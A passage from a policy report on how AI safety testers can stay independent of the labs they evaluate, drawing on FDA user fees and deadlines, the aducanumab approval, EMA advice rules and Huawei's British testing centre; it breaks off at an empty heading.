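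A law could make such commitments binding, but it would have to do more than require audits. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. But a developer that hires its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. To copy Gujarat, legislators would have to charge the labs a compulsory fee, have a public body assign the evaluators, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would bring the government back into the system, though a minister who wanted a favourable result would have less control over who ran the tests.

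A lottery would also need enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

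## Industry fees and review deadlines: evidence from medicines

A public agency can depend on the companies it judges as heavily as a private auditor does. No new drug may be sold in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since 1992 fees from drug companies have paid many of the people who decide on approvals. Because the FDA can refuse approval, which AISI cannot, its record is good evidence of how industry money affects a regulator that already has strong legal powers.

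### Fees in exchange for deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients went without treatment. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, meaning one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997 the standard deadline fell to 10 months. The FDA has to meet the deadlines for nine applications in ten.

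A company pays when it applies, recently more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and the FDA keeps the money if it turns the drug down. A refusal also counts as meeting the deadline, so a reviewer earns the agency no extra money by approving a drug. A single company also has little financial influence over the FDA. The agency calculates each year's rates from its resources and the number of applications it expects, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from the professional society RAPS. If one company stopped applying, the others would pay slightly more.

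The industry as a whole has more leverage. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding if it missed its targets. The agency has also become more dependent on the fees. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By the early 2020s, the industry paid for about two-thirds of all the agency's spending on human drugs, including generics, according to FDA fact sheets.

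Reviews became much faster. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a business lobby's case for renewing the fees, puts the average review in 1992 at more than 29 months. The median approval now takes 12 months for a standard drug and eight for a priority one. Comparing an average with a median probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was. The new medians equal the review deadlines plus the two months the FDA takes to accept an application for review, so the deadlines still seem to determine how long reviews take.

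### Negotiating the next five years

The fee programme ends every five years unless Congress renews it, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027. On 14 August 2026 the FDA published a draft commitment letter, which sets out proposed terms for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting fees. The final letter is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). A senior FDA official expects Congress to renew the programme whatever the results of the November midterm elections (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

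Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that the FDA and the industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to reach the draft. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of consultations. At the seventh, a half-hour online meeting in May 2026, officials confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

Minutes from the FDA show that the agency and the companies went through the letter's wording together, each proposing revisions for the other to accept. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* also lists a session on monitoring the safety of drugs after approval, so the companies had a say in how the FDA looks for mistakes in its own approvals, as well as in fees and deadlines.

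One of the bargains had little to do with reviewing drugs. The Trump administration wanted companies to run more of their early trials in the United States, and the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for running the first human trial abroad. By April 2026 the industry appeared to have got the penalty replaced with a $2 million discount for running that trial in the United States, though the agreement was not yet final, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA was in a weak position to insist on the penalty because it could lose much of its staff if the talks failed.

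Funding a regulator through fees doesn't free it from politics if the fees expire, because the bill to renew them gives politicians leverage too. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use that bill, which has to pass, as a bargaining chip.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, the best-known study of the deadlines. They thought a reviewer with a few weeks left before a deadline might approve a drug that needed more scrutiny. To test this, they compared the later safety problems of drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs it approved at other times. These problems were mainly market withdrawals and new "black-box" warnings,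 the most serious kind on an American drug label.

In the original paper, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 4.4 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The FDA then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed some.

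In the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others (about 11). The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The correction lowered the odds ratio for the two problems combined from about 5.3 to about 3.4. If three of the 13 drugs had actually been approved at some other time, the ratio would fall to about 2.

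Carpenter and a different group of colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data. They first traced the monthly chance of approval for 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen about twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month until 1997, then moved to the tenth when the deadline did. It is hard to think of a cause other than the deadline.

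They then looked at later safety problems among 337 drugs from after 1992, controlling for the disease, the year, the company's experience, and the drug's novelty and priority status. The ranges below are based on their standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
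| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Company drops a dosage form | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had more safety alerts. But the range for withdrawals is too wide to show much about the size of the effect, even if the effect is real.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector general, FDA staff had complained of too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. It was less clear whether near-deadline drugs were less likely than others to do so, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

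### The FDA's reply

FDA researchers did not accept the second study either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that it left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding further controls, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Confounding is a real possibility, because a difficult drug may both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and cause more safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues had tried to deal with this by matching similar drugs, but acknowledged that matching cannot remove every hidden difference.

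Another study from the agency's side gives reason to doubt that more time would have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most easily measured information in an FDA review did not predict later problems, except for priority review and a boxed warning at approval. If the danger isn't visible in the file, another month of review may not reveal it. But a careful reviewer might notice things that are hard to measure, or ask the company for more data.

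In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues made a broader comparison of drugs from before and after the 1992 act. They found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings, and concluded that the evidence did not support the critics' claim that faster reviews had compromised safety.

This conflicts with Carpenter's finding less than it seems to. In the corrected 2008 data, just over a quarter of the drugs were approved near the deadline. If 15 per cent of these had severe problems and 5 per cent of the rest did, the overall rate would be just under 8 per cent. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, especially if the extra reviewers made other decisions safer.

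The economist Clark Nardinelli, who wrote the FDA's letter of reply in 2008, co-wrote all three papers. The agency was defending its own decisions, though it knows its records well and the papers may still be right. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established. The harm to safety is plausible but disputed, and the evidence for it comes from a few dozen drugs at most.

### Deadlines with no money attached

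More recent research points to time pressure even where no fee is at stake. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied thousands of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved far more drugs in December than in any other month, although none had a formal year-end quota. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so budget reporting can't explain its December rush.

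Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to clear pending applications before the year ended. The December drugs were no more novel than those approved in other months, and companies did not seem to have timed their applications for when regulators were busy. In years when a larger share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs also had more adverse effects per drug.

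To estimate the harm, they started with 77 December drugs a year in the United States and the EU. Drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 reported adverse effects each, so a 20 per cent excess for the December drugs is about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. These totals are very rough, because a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the adverse effect, and widely used drugs attract more reports, although the pattern remained after controlling for market size in the American data.

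Cohen and colleagues suggest that a hurried regulator would approve a drug instead of rejecting it because people count approvals as output, while nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also protest at once when a regulator rejects a drug, but the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The same bias could affect an AI tester, whose managers are likely to count completed evaluations.

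### What faster approval was worth

The deadline studies measure harms but not the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure both in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated how much earlier drugs reached the market because of the fee acts, then used sales to estimate what the extra time on the market was worth to companies and patients. The total was between $14 billion and $31 billion. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, this equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

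To estimate the harm, the researchers looked at drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. They attributed all the harm from these drugs to the acts, even though some of the drugs would have reached the market anyway. This gave what they called an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost. The estimated gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

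The method uses sales to measure health, so it will overvalue a drug that doctors prescribe widely but that does little good. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. And since it evaluates the fee acts as a whole, it can't show how much of the gain came from hard deadlines and how much from hiring more reviewers.

Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. Faster FDA reviews may have saved many lives, while decisions made in the last weeks before deadlines may have led to some deaths. If so, the FDA should keep the reviewers and make the deadline less abrupt. The 2026 draft terms would make it somewhat less abrupt. They include an optional one-time extension, according to Arnold & Porter, and a promise of feedback on labels one or two months before the decision is due, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Earlier work on labels would relieve pressure at the stage that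 worried Carpenter and colleagues.

### Where the reviewers went next

Unlike fees, which go to the agency, job offers from drug companies benefit reviewers personally. In *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (2016), Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. By the time of the study, 26 had left the FDA, and 15 of those had gone to work or consult for drug companies. That is 58 per cent of those who left and 27 per cent of all the reviewers.

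The study shows that many reviewers could reasonably expect an industry job. It can't show that this changed their decisions, because Bien and Prasad did not compare the reviews of those who joined companies with the reviews of those who stayed. With only 15 people, such a comparison would have been weak evidence anyway. A cancer doctor who knows how the FDA works also has few other employers to choose from, so the moves may reflect the job market more than any favours.

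Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing-home inspectors' hopes of an industry job explained little about how toughly they enforced the standards. AI testers' job prospects probably resemble those of FDA reviewers, since the labs want the testers' rare skills.

### Advisers with one tie and with several

Outside advisers leave better evidence, because they vote on particular drugs. The FDA refers difficult applications to committees of doctors and scientists, some of whom have worked for the drug's maker or its competitors. The agency does not have to follow their advice, and in 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted against it.

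Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011 in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Members with a financial tie only to the company behind the drug had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had odds about five times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties.

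Under these ratios, if a member without ties would vote for a drug half the time, a member with a tie only to its maker would vote for it about 60 per cent of the time, and a member who sat on only that company's advisory board would do so about 83 per cent of the time.

This is evidence about votes, not just opportunities, but it doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already believe in its drug. The cause matters less to an agency choosing advisers than to a researcher, because a member with one tie is a poor choice as a neutral judge either way. The result for members with several ties is weaker support for letting them vote, because their odds were still 1.16 times those of members without ties and the study could not rule out a modest bias.

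Ties to several companies may also fail to help when the companies all want the same thing. An adviser who works for three drug companies has no reason to favour one's drug over another's, but may still sympathise with all three when they ask for shorter trials. AISI has agreements with three competing labs, which should give it little reason to favour one over another. But the labs could be on the same side about whether Parliament should regulate frontier models at all.

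### From drug fees to access, credits and staff time

Fees and deadlines both began in 1992, so comparing the FDA before and after that date can't separate their effects. Carpenter's studies of later safety problems compared only drugs reviewed under the fee system, so if the link they found is real, it is an effect of timing. The fees do, however, give the FDA a strong reason to meet its deadlines. None of the studies above shows that industry fees by themselves make the FDA more lenient.

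An AI tester can therefore have the deadline problem without accepting any money. In the worked example, the lab chooses the release date and gives the scientists the model six weeks before it. A drug stays off the market if the FDA misses a deadline, but a lab can release its model before a voluntary tester has finished, so the tester has even more reason to hurry than the FDA does. A government could begin the review period only when the tester has a working model and all the documents, allow one extension, and require the tester to publish which tests it did not finish.

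AI testers often receive help in kind instead of fees:

| What a lab provides | Nearest equivalent in medicines | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free access to a model | The application that a drug company has to file | A company can't sell a drug without applying, but a lab can usually release a model without giving a tester access |
| Computing credits | The user fee | The FDA's rates apply to every company, but a lab decides how much credit to give and when to stop |
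| Engineers' time | An adviser who works for the drug's maker | FDA advisers vote at a recorded meeting, but an engineer may shape a result in a private conversation |

A lab that can withdraw access to its models has leverage over its tester that no drug company has over the FDA. If one of a tester's three partner labs withdraws, the tester loses a third of its subject matter, and adjusting the other labs' fees won't give it access to the missing model. A law requiring access would bring the tester's position closer to the FDA's.

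Computing credits are easier to replace. Suppose a tester needs $6 million of computing a year and three labs each donate $2 million in credits. If one lab stops after a bad result, the tester loses a third of its capacity. A law could instead charge all three labs a compulsory fee, adjust the rate to raise $6 million each year, and let the tester buy computing wherever it likes. The FDA's experience suggests that the law should not have an expiry date that would force the tester to renegotiate with the industry, and should give the labs no say in how the tester works.

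Under either law, a tester may still need an engineer from the lab to explain an odd result. That engineer is tied to only one company, which is the kind of tie that worried Pham-Kanter, and the tie is stronger than those of most of the committee members she studied. Asking a rival lab's engineer as well would balance the advice, but it would mean showing a competitor an unreleased model. University scientists with no ties to any lab can give a safer second opinion, if the tester is free to show them the evidence.

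## Advising a company before judging its product: evidence from medicines

Drug companies usually meet the regulator long before they apply for approval. Officials advise them on trial design, including which patients to enrol and what to measure, so that reviewers will get the evidence they need. A government does much the same when it designs safety tests with an AI lab and then judges the lab's model. In both cases, officials may find it hard to reject a product after helping to produce the evidence for it.

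The American approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how far a regulator can go in helping a company. In Europe, where regulators routinely advise companies, the dispute has been about whether the adviser may also lead the later assessment.

### A year of joint analysis

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that reduces plaques of the protein amyloid in the brain. Biogen began two large trials of it in 2015. In March 2019 it stopped both after an interim check, called a futility analysis, suggested that neither had a realistic chance of success.

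Biogen then looked at three more months of data. In one trial, EMERGE, the high dose now met its main goal, though the benefit's importance to patients was questionable. The other trial, ENGAGE, still failed, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a comparison of Alzheimer's drugs.

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, described the findings to Billy Dunn at a neurology conference. Dunn ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, which would review the drug, and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. Biogen applied for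 approval in July 2020.

It is reasonable to re-examine a failed trial, but analysts can easily find something encouraging by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking effective in any one comparison. If analysts make ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks good is about 22 per cent. Someone therefore has to ask the analysts how many comparisons they made.

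The FDA's statisticians had that job. In September 2019, their reviewer told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, the working group stopped inviting the statistics division to its meetings.

### One briefing document with two authors

The FDA asked a committee of outside experts to vote on aducanumab in November 2020. The agency and a drug's maker normally write separate briefing documents for such a committee. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs.

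Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to the company's arguments. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section. The paragraph appears there in the final version, so committee members reading it would have thought Biogen wrote it.

Ten of the committee's 11 members voted against treating EMERGE alone as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reports that members also accused the FDA of bias in how it presented the analyses.

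### Approval by another route

On 7 April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also responded unfavourably to the application. Officials then turned to accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate endpoint here was the amount of amyloid plaque. Three weeks after the council met, officials told Biogen about the change, and on 7 June the FDA approved the drug.

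Nobody had put this argument to the outside advisers. Dunn had told them in November that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. In its 2018 guidance, the agency had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA explained that it had since looked at data from three drug programmes, some of which had not been available in November. The director of its biostatistics office dissented, seeing too little evidence for any kind of approval.

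The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. FDA officials had recommended this broad wording. Leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's team worried that supporting it would damage the company's credibility, but according to an internal document, there was "NO plan to push back". The FDA narrowed the label a month after approving the drug, following public criticism.

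Three of the outside advisers resigned in protest. Some complained that the process had made a mockery of their role, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

### Whether the collaboration changed the verdict

The FDA has defended working closely with Biogen. "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies", it told Fortune (2022), because it needs adequate information to make decisions. Its internal review, completed a week before the approval, found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate. The reviewers gave weight to the lack of good treatments for Alzheimer's and to Dunn's view that the EMERGE trial might be "a home run".

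The same review also criticised the collaboration, finding that the amount of contact "exceeded the norm in some respects", that managers had dealt with the statisticians' objections too late, and that a joint briefing document was inappropriate when FDA reviewers disagreed so much. According to the House committees, the agency had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the further analysis needed to understand the data, so Dunn's optimism could not have rested on that analysis.

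The timing makes it hard to tell whether Dunn favoured the drug because he had worked on it with Biogen for a year or agreed to the work because he already favoured it. He had suggested the first formal meeting, and he was still in a leading role two years later, when he signed the approval letter.

Some evidence suggests that the collaboration was not the main cause of aducanumab's approval. The senior officials who backed accelerated approval included the heads of the FDA's cancer and biologics centres, which had not run the working group. Two later drugs that also target amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, may modestly slow cognitive decline, according to *The many meanings of Alzheimer’s disease and why they matter*. So the idea behind the approval was not absurd, even if the evidence for aducanumab was poor.

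Urgent medical need is a weaker explanation for the broad label. The FDA argued that the drug would bind to amyloid at any stage of the disease and that patients who got worse should not lose access to it. But a regulator had proposed a wider claim than the company's own specialists thought the trials supported, which suggests that at least some officials had lost their impartiality about the drug.

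### Record-keeping and dissent

Two of the FDA's internal safeguards failed, the first being record-keeping. FDA files showed 13 meetings with Biogen, while congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. The House committees also identified 66 calls and substantive email exchanges with no official record. Biogen kept the notes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA. An investigator who wanted to know which side had suggested an analysis would have to rely on the company's account or people's memories.

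The process for handling internal dissent failed too. The statistics division received the joint briefing document only two or three days before its comments were due, at least a month after others had started writing it. Dunn reported meeting the division's leaders to settle the dispute, but its director didn't recall any such meeting. In October Dunn concluded that resolving the disagreement would mean postponing the advisory committee meeting, and went ahead with the meeting anyway. The finished document leaned towards approval and gave the statisticians' view less weight.

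The FDA has been slow to fix either problem. Its own review recommended better records in May 2021, and the House committees did the same in December 2022. In January 2025 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made a similar recommendation, which the FDA accepted. The FDA rejected another recommendation that would have sent more accelerated approvals to an internal council, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

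The inspector general's investigation also gives some idea of how unusual the case was. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and identified concerns with three, including aducanumab, but found no malfeasance or systemic problem. But missing records limit what such an audit can show. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was still unknown whether the undocumented meetings with Biogen were an aberration.

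### Checks from outside

Outsiders did better, although none of them stopped the approval. The advisory committee examined the evidence in public and rejected it before the agency decided. Officials could avoid a second vote by changing the legal basis for approval, but because the first vote was public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, prompted the FDA's internal review with two letters complaining about the agency's closeness to Biogen. The congressional report gave a detailed count of the agency's contacts with the company 18 months after the approval, although the exact number is still unknown. By then, investigators had gone through more than 500,000 pages of documents, which neither Public Citizen nor the advisory committee had the power to do.

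Payers had the largest practical effect. Several hospitals and insurers declined to use or cover the drug in 2021, and Biogen earned $3 million from it, after forecasting peak sales of up to $18 billion a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation a month later and withdrew the drug in January 2024.

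Medicare belongs to the same government department as the FDA, but it had to answer a different question and had a strong financial reason to be sceptical. Biogen had calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year. A public buyer is a useful second check on a regulator only if it could lose heavily from a bad product. The welfare ministry in the worked example has the opposite incentive to Medicare, because the lab's new model would save it money.

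### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which recommends whether the EU should authorise a drug, gives companies scientific advice for a fee. About two-thirds of the drugs for which companies seek authorisation have had it. The process has two stages:

1. Before the company runs its main trials, two experts called coordinators draft the advice with their teams. A working party of 24 members discusses it, and the EMA's main committee on human medicines adopts it.
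2. When the company applies for authorisation, the committee appoints two of its members as rapporteurs. Each leads a separate assessment of the evidence, and the committee then votes on the drug.

The advice does not bind the company or the EMA, and it mostly concerns future studies. Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* that advisers do not judge a trial's data in advance, though early results inform their recommendations. The FDA's working group took a greater risk by analysing trials whose disappointing results everyone already knew.

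European practice still allowed the same person to advise a company and later judge its product. In about a tenth of assessments in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had earlier coordinated the advice on the same drug. In one assessment each year, both rapporteurs had done so.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates how EU bodies behave, opened an inquiry into this in 2017. The EMA defended the overlap, arguing that some fields have very few qualified experts and that excluding any of them could harm public health. It also stressed that committees make the decisions. *EMA to Implement Ombudsman’s Recommendations on Avoiding Bias* (Mezher, 2019) quotes the agency's director as writing that "no single person has the final say". Most of the national regulators and companies O'Reilly consulted agreed, and some argued that using the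 same experts made assessments more consistent.

O'Reilly answered in the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* that coordinators and rapporteurs can strongly influence the debate because they write the drafts their colleagues discuss. Someone who has told a company how to run a trial may be reluctant to say later that the trial was inadequate. O'Reilly's case rested on the risk of bias and on how the overlap in roles would look to the public. She did not identify any drug that the EMA had misjudged because of such bias.

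She closed the inquiry in July 2019 with five suggestions:

- The EMA should separate advisers from assessors as far as possible.
- It should consider people's earlier advisory work when it appoints rapporteurs.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in advising on the drug.
- If the EMA has to appoint a former adviser, it should record its reasons and publish them.
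- After authorisation, it should publish a detailed log of the advice, with the experts' names.

In November 2019 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed to introduce the separation "to the greatest extent possible", with an exception for scarce expertise, and to publish the log with the coordinators' names. Its formal appointment rules, previously updated in 2014, took much longer to change. Under the EMA's procedural advice on these appointments (2025), rapporteurs should in principle not have coordinated advice on the same drug. Only one of the two rapporteurs can be exempted, and only if nobody else has adequate expertise.

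Gravanis and colleagues, who work for the EMA and national regulators, consider the separation feasible if the regulators have enough staff. But they also describe a pilot scheme, begun in June 2024, that brings advice and review closer together for a different decision, whether a clinical trial may go ahead. National regulators make that decision, and under the pilot at least one advice coordinator should come from a country expected to lead the review of the trial application. The regulators evidently considered consistency between advice and review more important in this case than keeping them separate.

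### Whether early advice improves applications

A rule that keeps advisers away from assessments has a drawback only if their knowledge is valuable. The EMA told O'Reilly that 15 per cent of developers who followed its advice failed to win authorisation, compared with 25 per cent of all applicants. The 25 per cent includes those who followed the advice, so the failure rate among other applicants was higher. If half of all applicants followed the advice, the rate for the other half would have been 35 per cent.

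An earlier analysis by Hofer and colleagues found a bigger difference. Among applications from 2008 to 2012, 85 per cent of those that followed the EMA's advice succeeded, compared with 41 per cent of those that did not, according to *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies*.

Good advice would produce this pattern by making trials better. But companies that follow advice may also be more competent or have more promising drugs. Assessors might also go easier on a trial that they or their colleagues had helped to design, which is the bias that worried O'Reilly. The figures therefore can't show how much of the benefit is real.

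Comparing companies that sought advice with those that didn't is also difficult. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants had sought advice and 18 had not, and that most of the 18 had products that were not new in their class. Companies may skip advice when they already know what the EMA will ask for. If so, a simple comparison would make advice look less useful than it is.

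A fairer test would look only at companies that followed the advice, and compare drugs assessed by a former coordinator with drugs assessed by someone new. If both groups succeeded equally often, bias would be an unlikely explanation. The EMA's overlap is about 10 per cent, so at 80 assessments a year it would take ten years to collect 80 drugs assessed by a former coordinator.

### Applying the European rule to AI testing

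Suppose the lab's engineers in the worked example argue that three of the seven successful attacks on hospital software were unrealistic. Excluding them would lower the success rate from 35 per cent (7 of 20) to 24 per cent (4 of 17). The engineers may be right, but a scientist who helped design the model's safeguards is the wrong person to decide. The institute could reduce such disputes by agreeing with the lab, before testing starts, on what counts as a realistic attack and how many successful attacks would mean the model fails.

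For disputes that remain, it could follow the European minimum of two lead assessors, at least one of whom has never advised the lab on that model. If an institute has six specialists in cyberattacks and four have worked with the lab, either of the other two could be the independent assessor. But if one leaves and the other joins the next joint project, nobody is eligible. The EMA can look for a replacement among regulators across Europe. AISI, which does joint research with the labs it tests, has no comparable network, so the EMA's argument about scarce experts is stronger for AI.

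The EMA can also approve a method separately from any company's application. A developer can ask it to assess a new measurement, such as a biomarker for selecting patients, for one defined use. The agency publishes its opinion for public consultation before making it final. An AI institute could do the same with a new safety test, so that rival labs and university scientists could point out the test's flaws before any model's release depended on the score. The institute would have to keep the test questions secret, because a lab could otherwise train its model to answer them.

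## Company-funded testing and state ownership: evidence from telecoms

Britain has already let a company employ the people who tested its products for the government. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, ran a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that searched Huawei products for security flaws. The testers found many flaws and reported them candidly, but most of the equipment stayed in use. Telecoms also provides good statistics on what happens when a state owns part of a company it regulates, an arrangement OpenAI's chief executive has proposed for the American government.

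### How Huawei came to test its own equipment

In 2003 BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade of its network. Officials did not raise the security risks with ministers until 2006, a year after BT had signed the contract, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). They knew a 1984 law let the government intervene. But using it would have meant compensating BT and probably defending the decision in court, and they thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

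The fear was that the Chinese state could use flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt British communications. In November 2010, Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to manage this risk. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, and the British government vetted them to the level it requires of its own intelligence officers.

The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies disliked the arrangement. It wrote that self-policing was "highly unlikely either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" enough assurance (quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*). It wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to employ the testers, or at least to audit them and help choose them.

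The UK government let Huawei keep employing the people who tested its products. In its report *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the National Security Adviser accepted that this arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but concluded that it was the best way to give the testers full access to Huawei's code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also have become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ had stood between Huawei and its customers.

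In return, the government added an oversight board in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. Two more Huawei managers, the head of HCSEC, civil servants, and security staff from BT and Vodafone also had seats. The board made decisions by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

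The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the main safeguards and some of the problems with them:

| Safeguard | How it worked | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | GCHQ led the selection of senior staff and sponsored everyone's security clearance | Few people had the skills and could also pass the vetting |
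| Simultaneous reporting | The testers sent each result to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time | In three cases in 2019 Huawei received a report first, though the flaws were minor |
| Independence audit | Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei was interfering with budgets, hiring, test plans or reports; the government paid | The same firm did every audit, the Huawei deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor, and the audit did not cover the quality of the tests |
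| Technical review | The NCSC judged the testers' skills and methods | The NCSC also managed the government's relationship with Huawei on security |

The audit could detect small failures. The 2019 audit found that five of the 30 pieces of hardware and three of the 27 pieces of software requested from Huawei had arrived late. One delay held up a scheduled review until a tester complained to the centre's managing director.

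### What the testers reported

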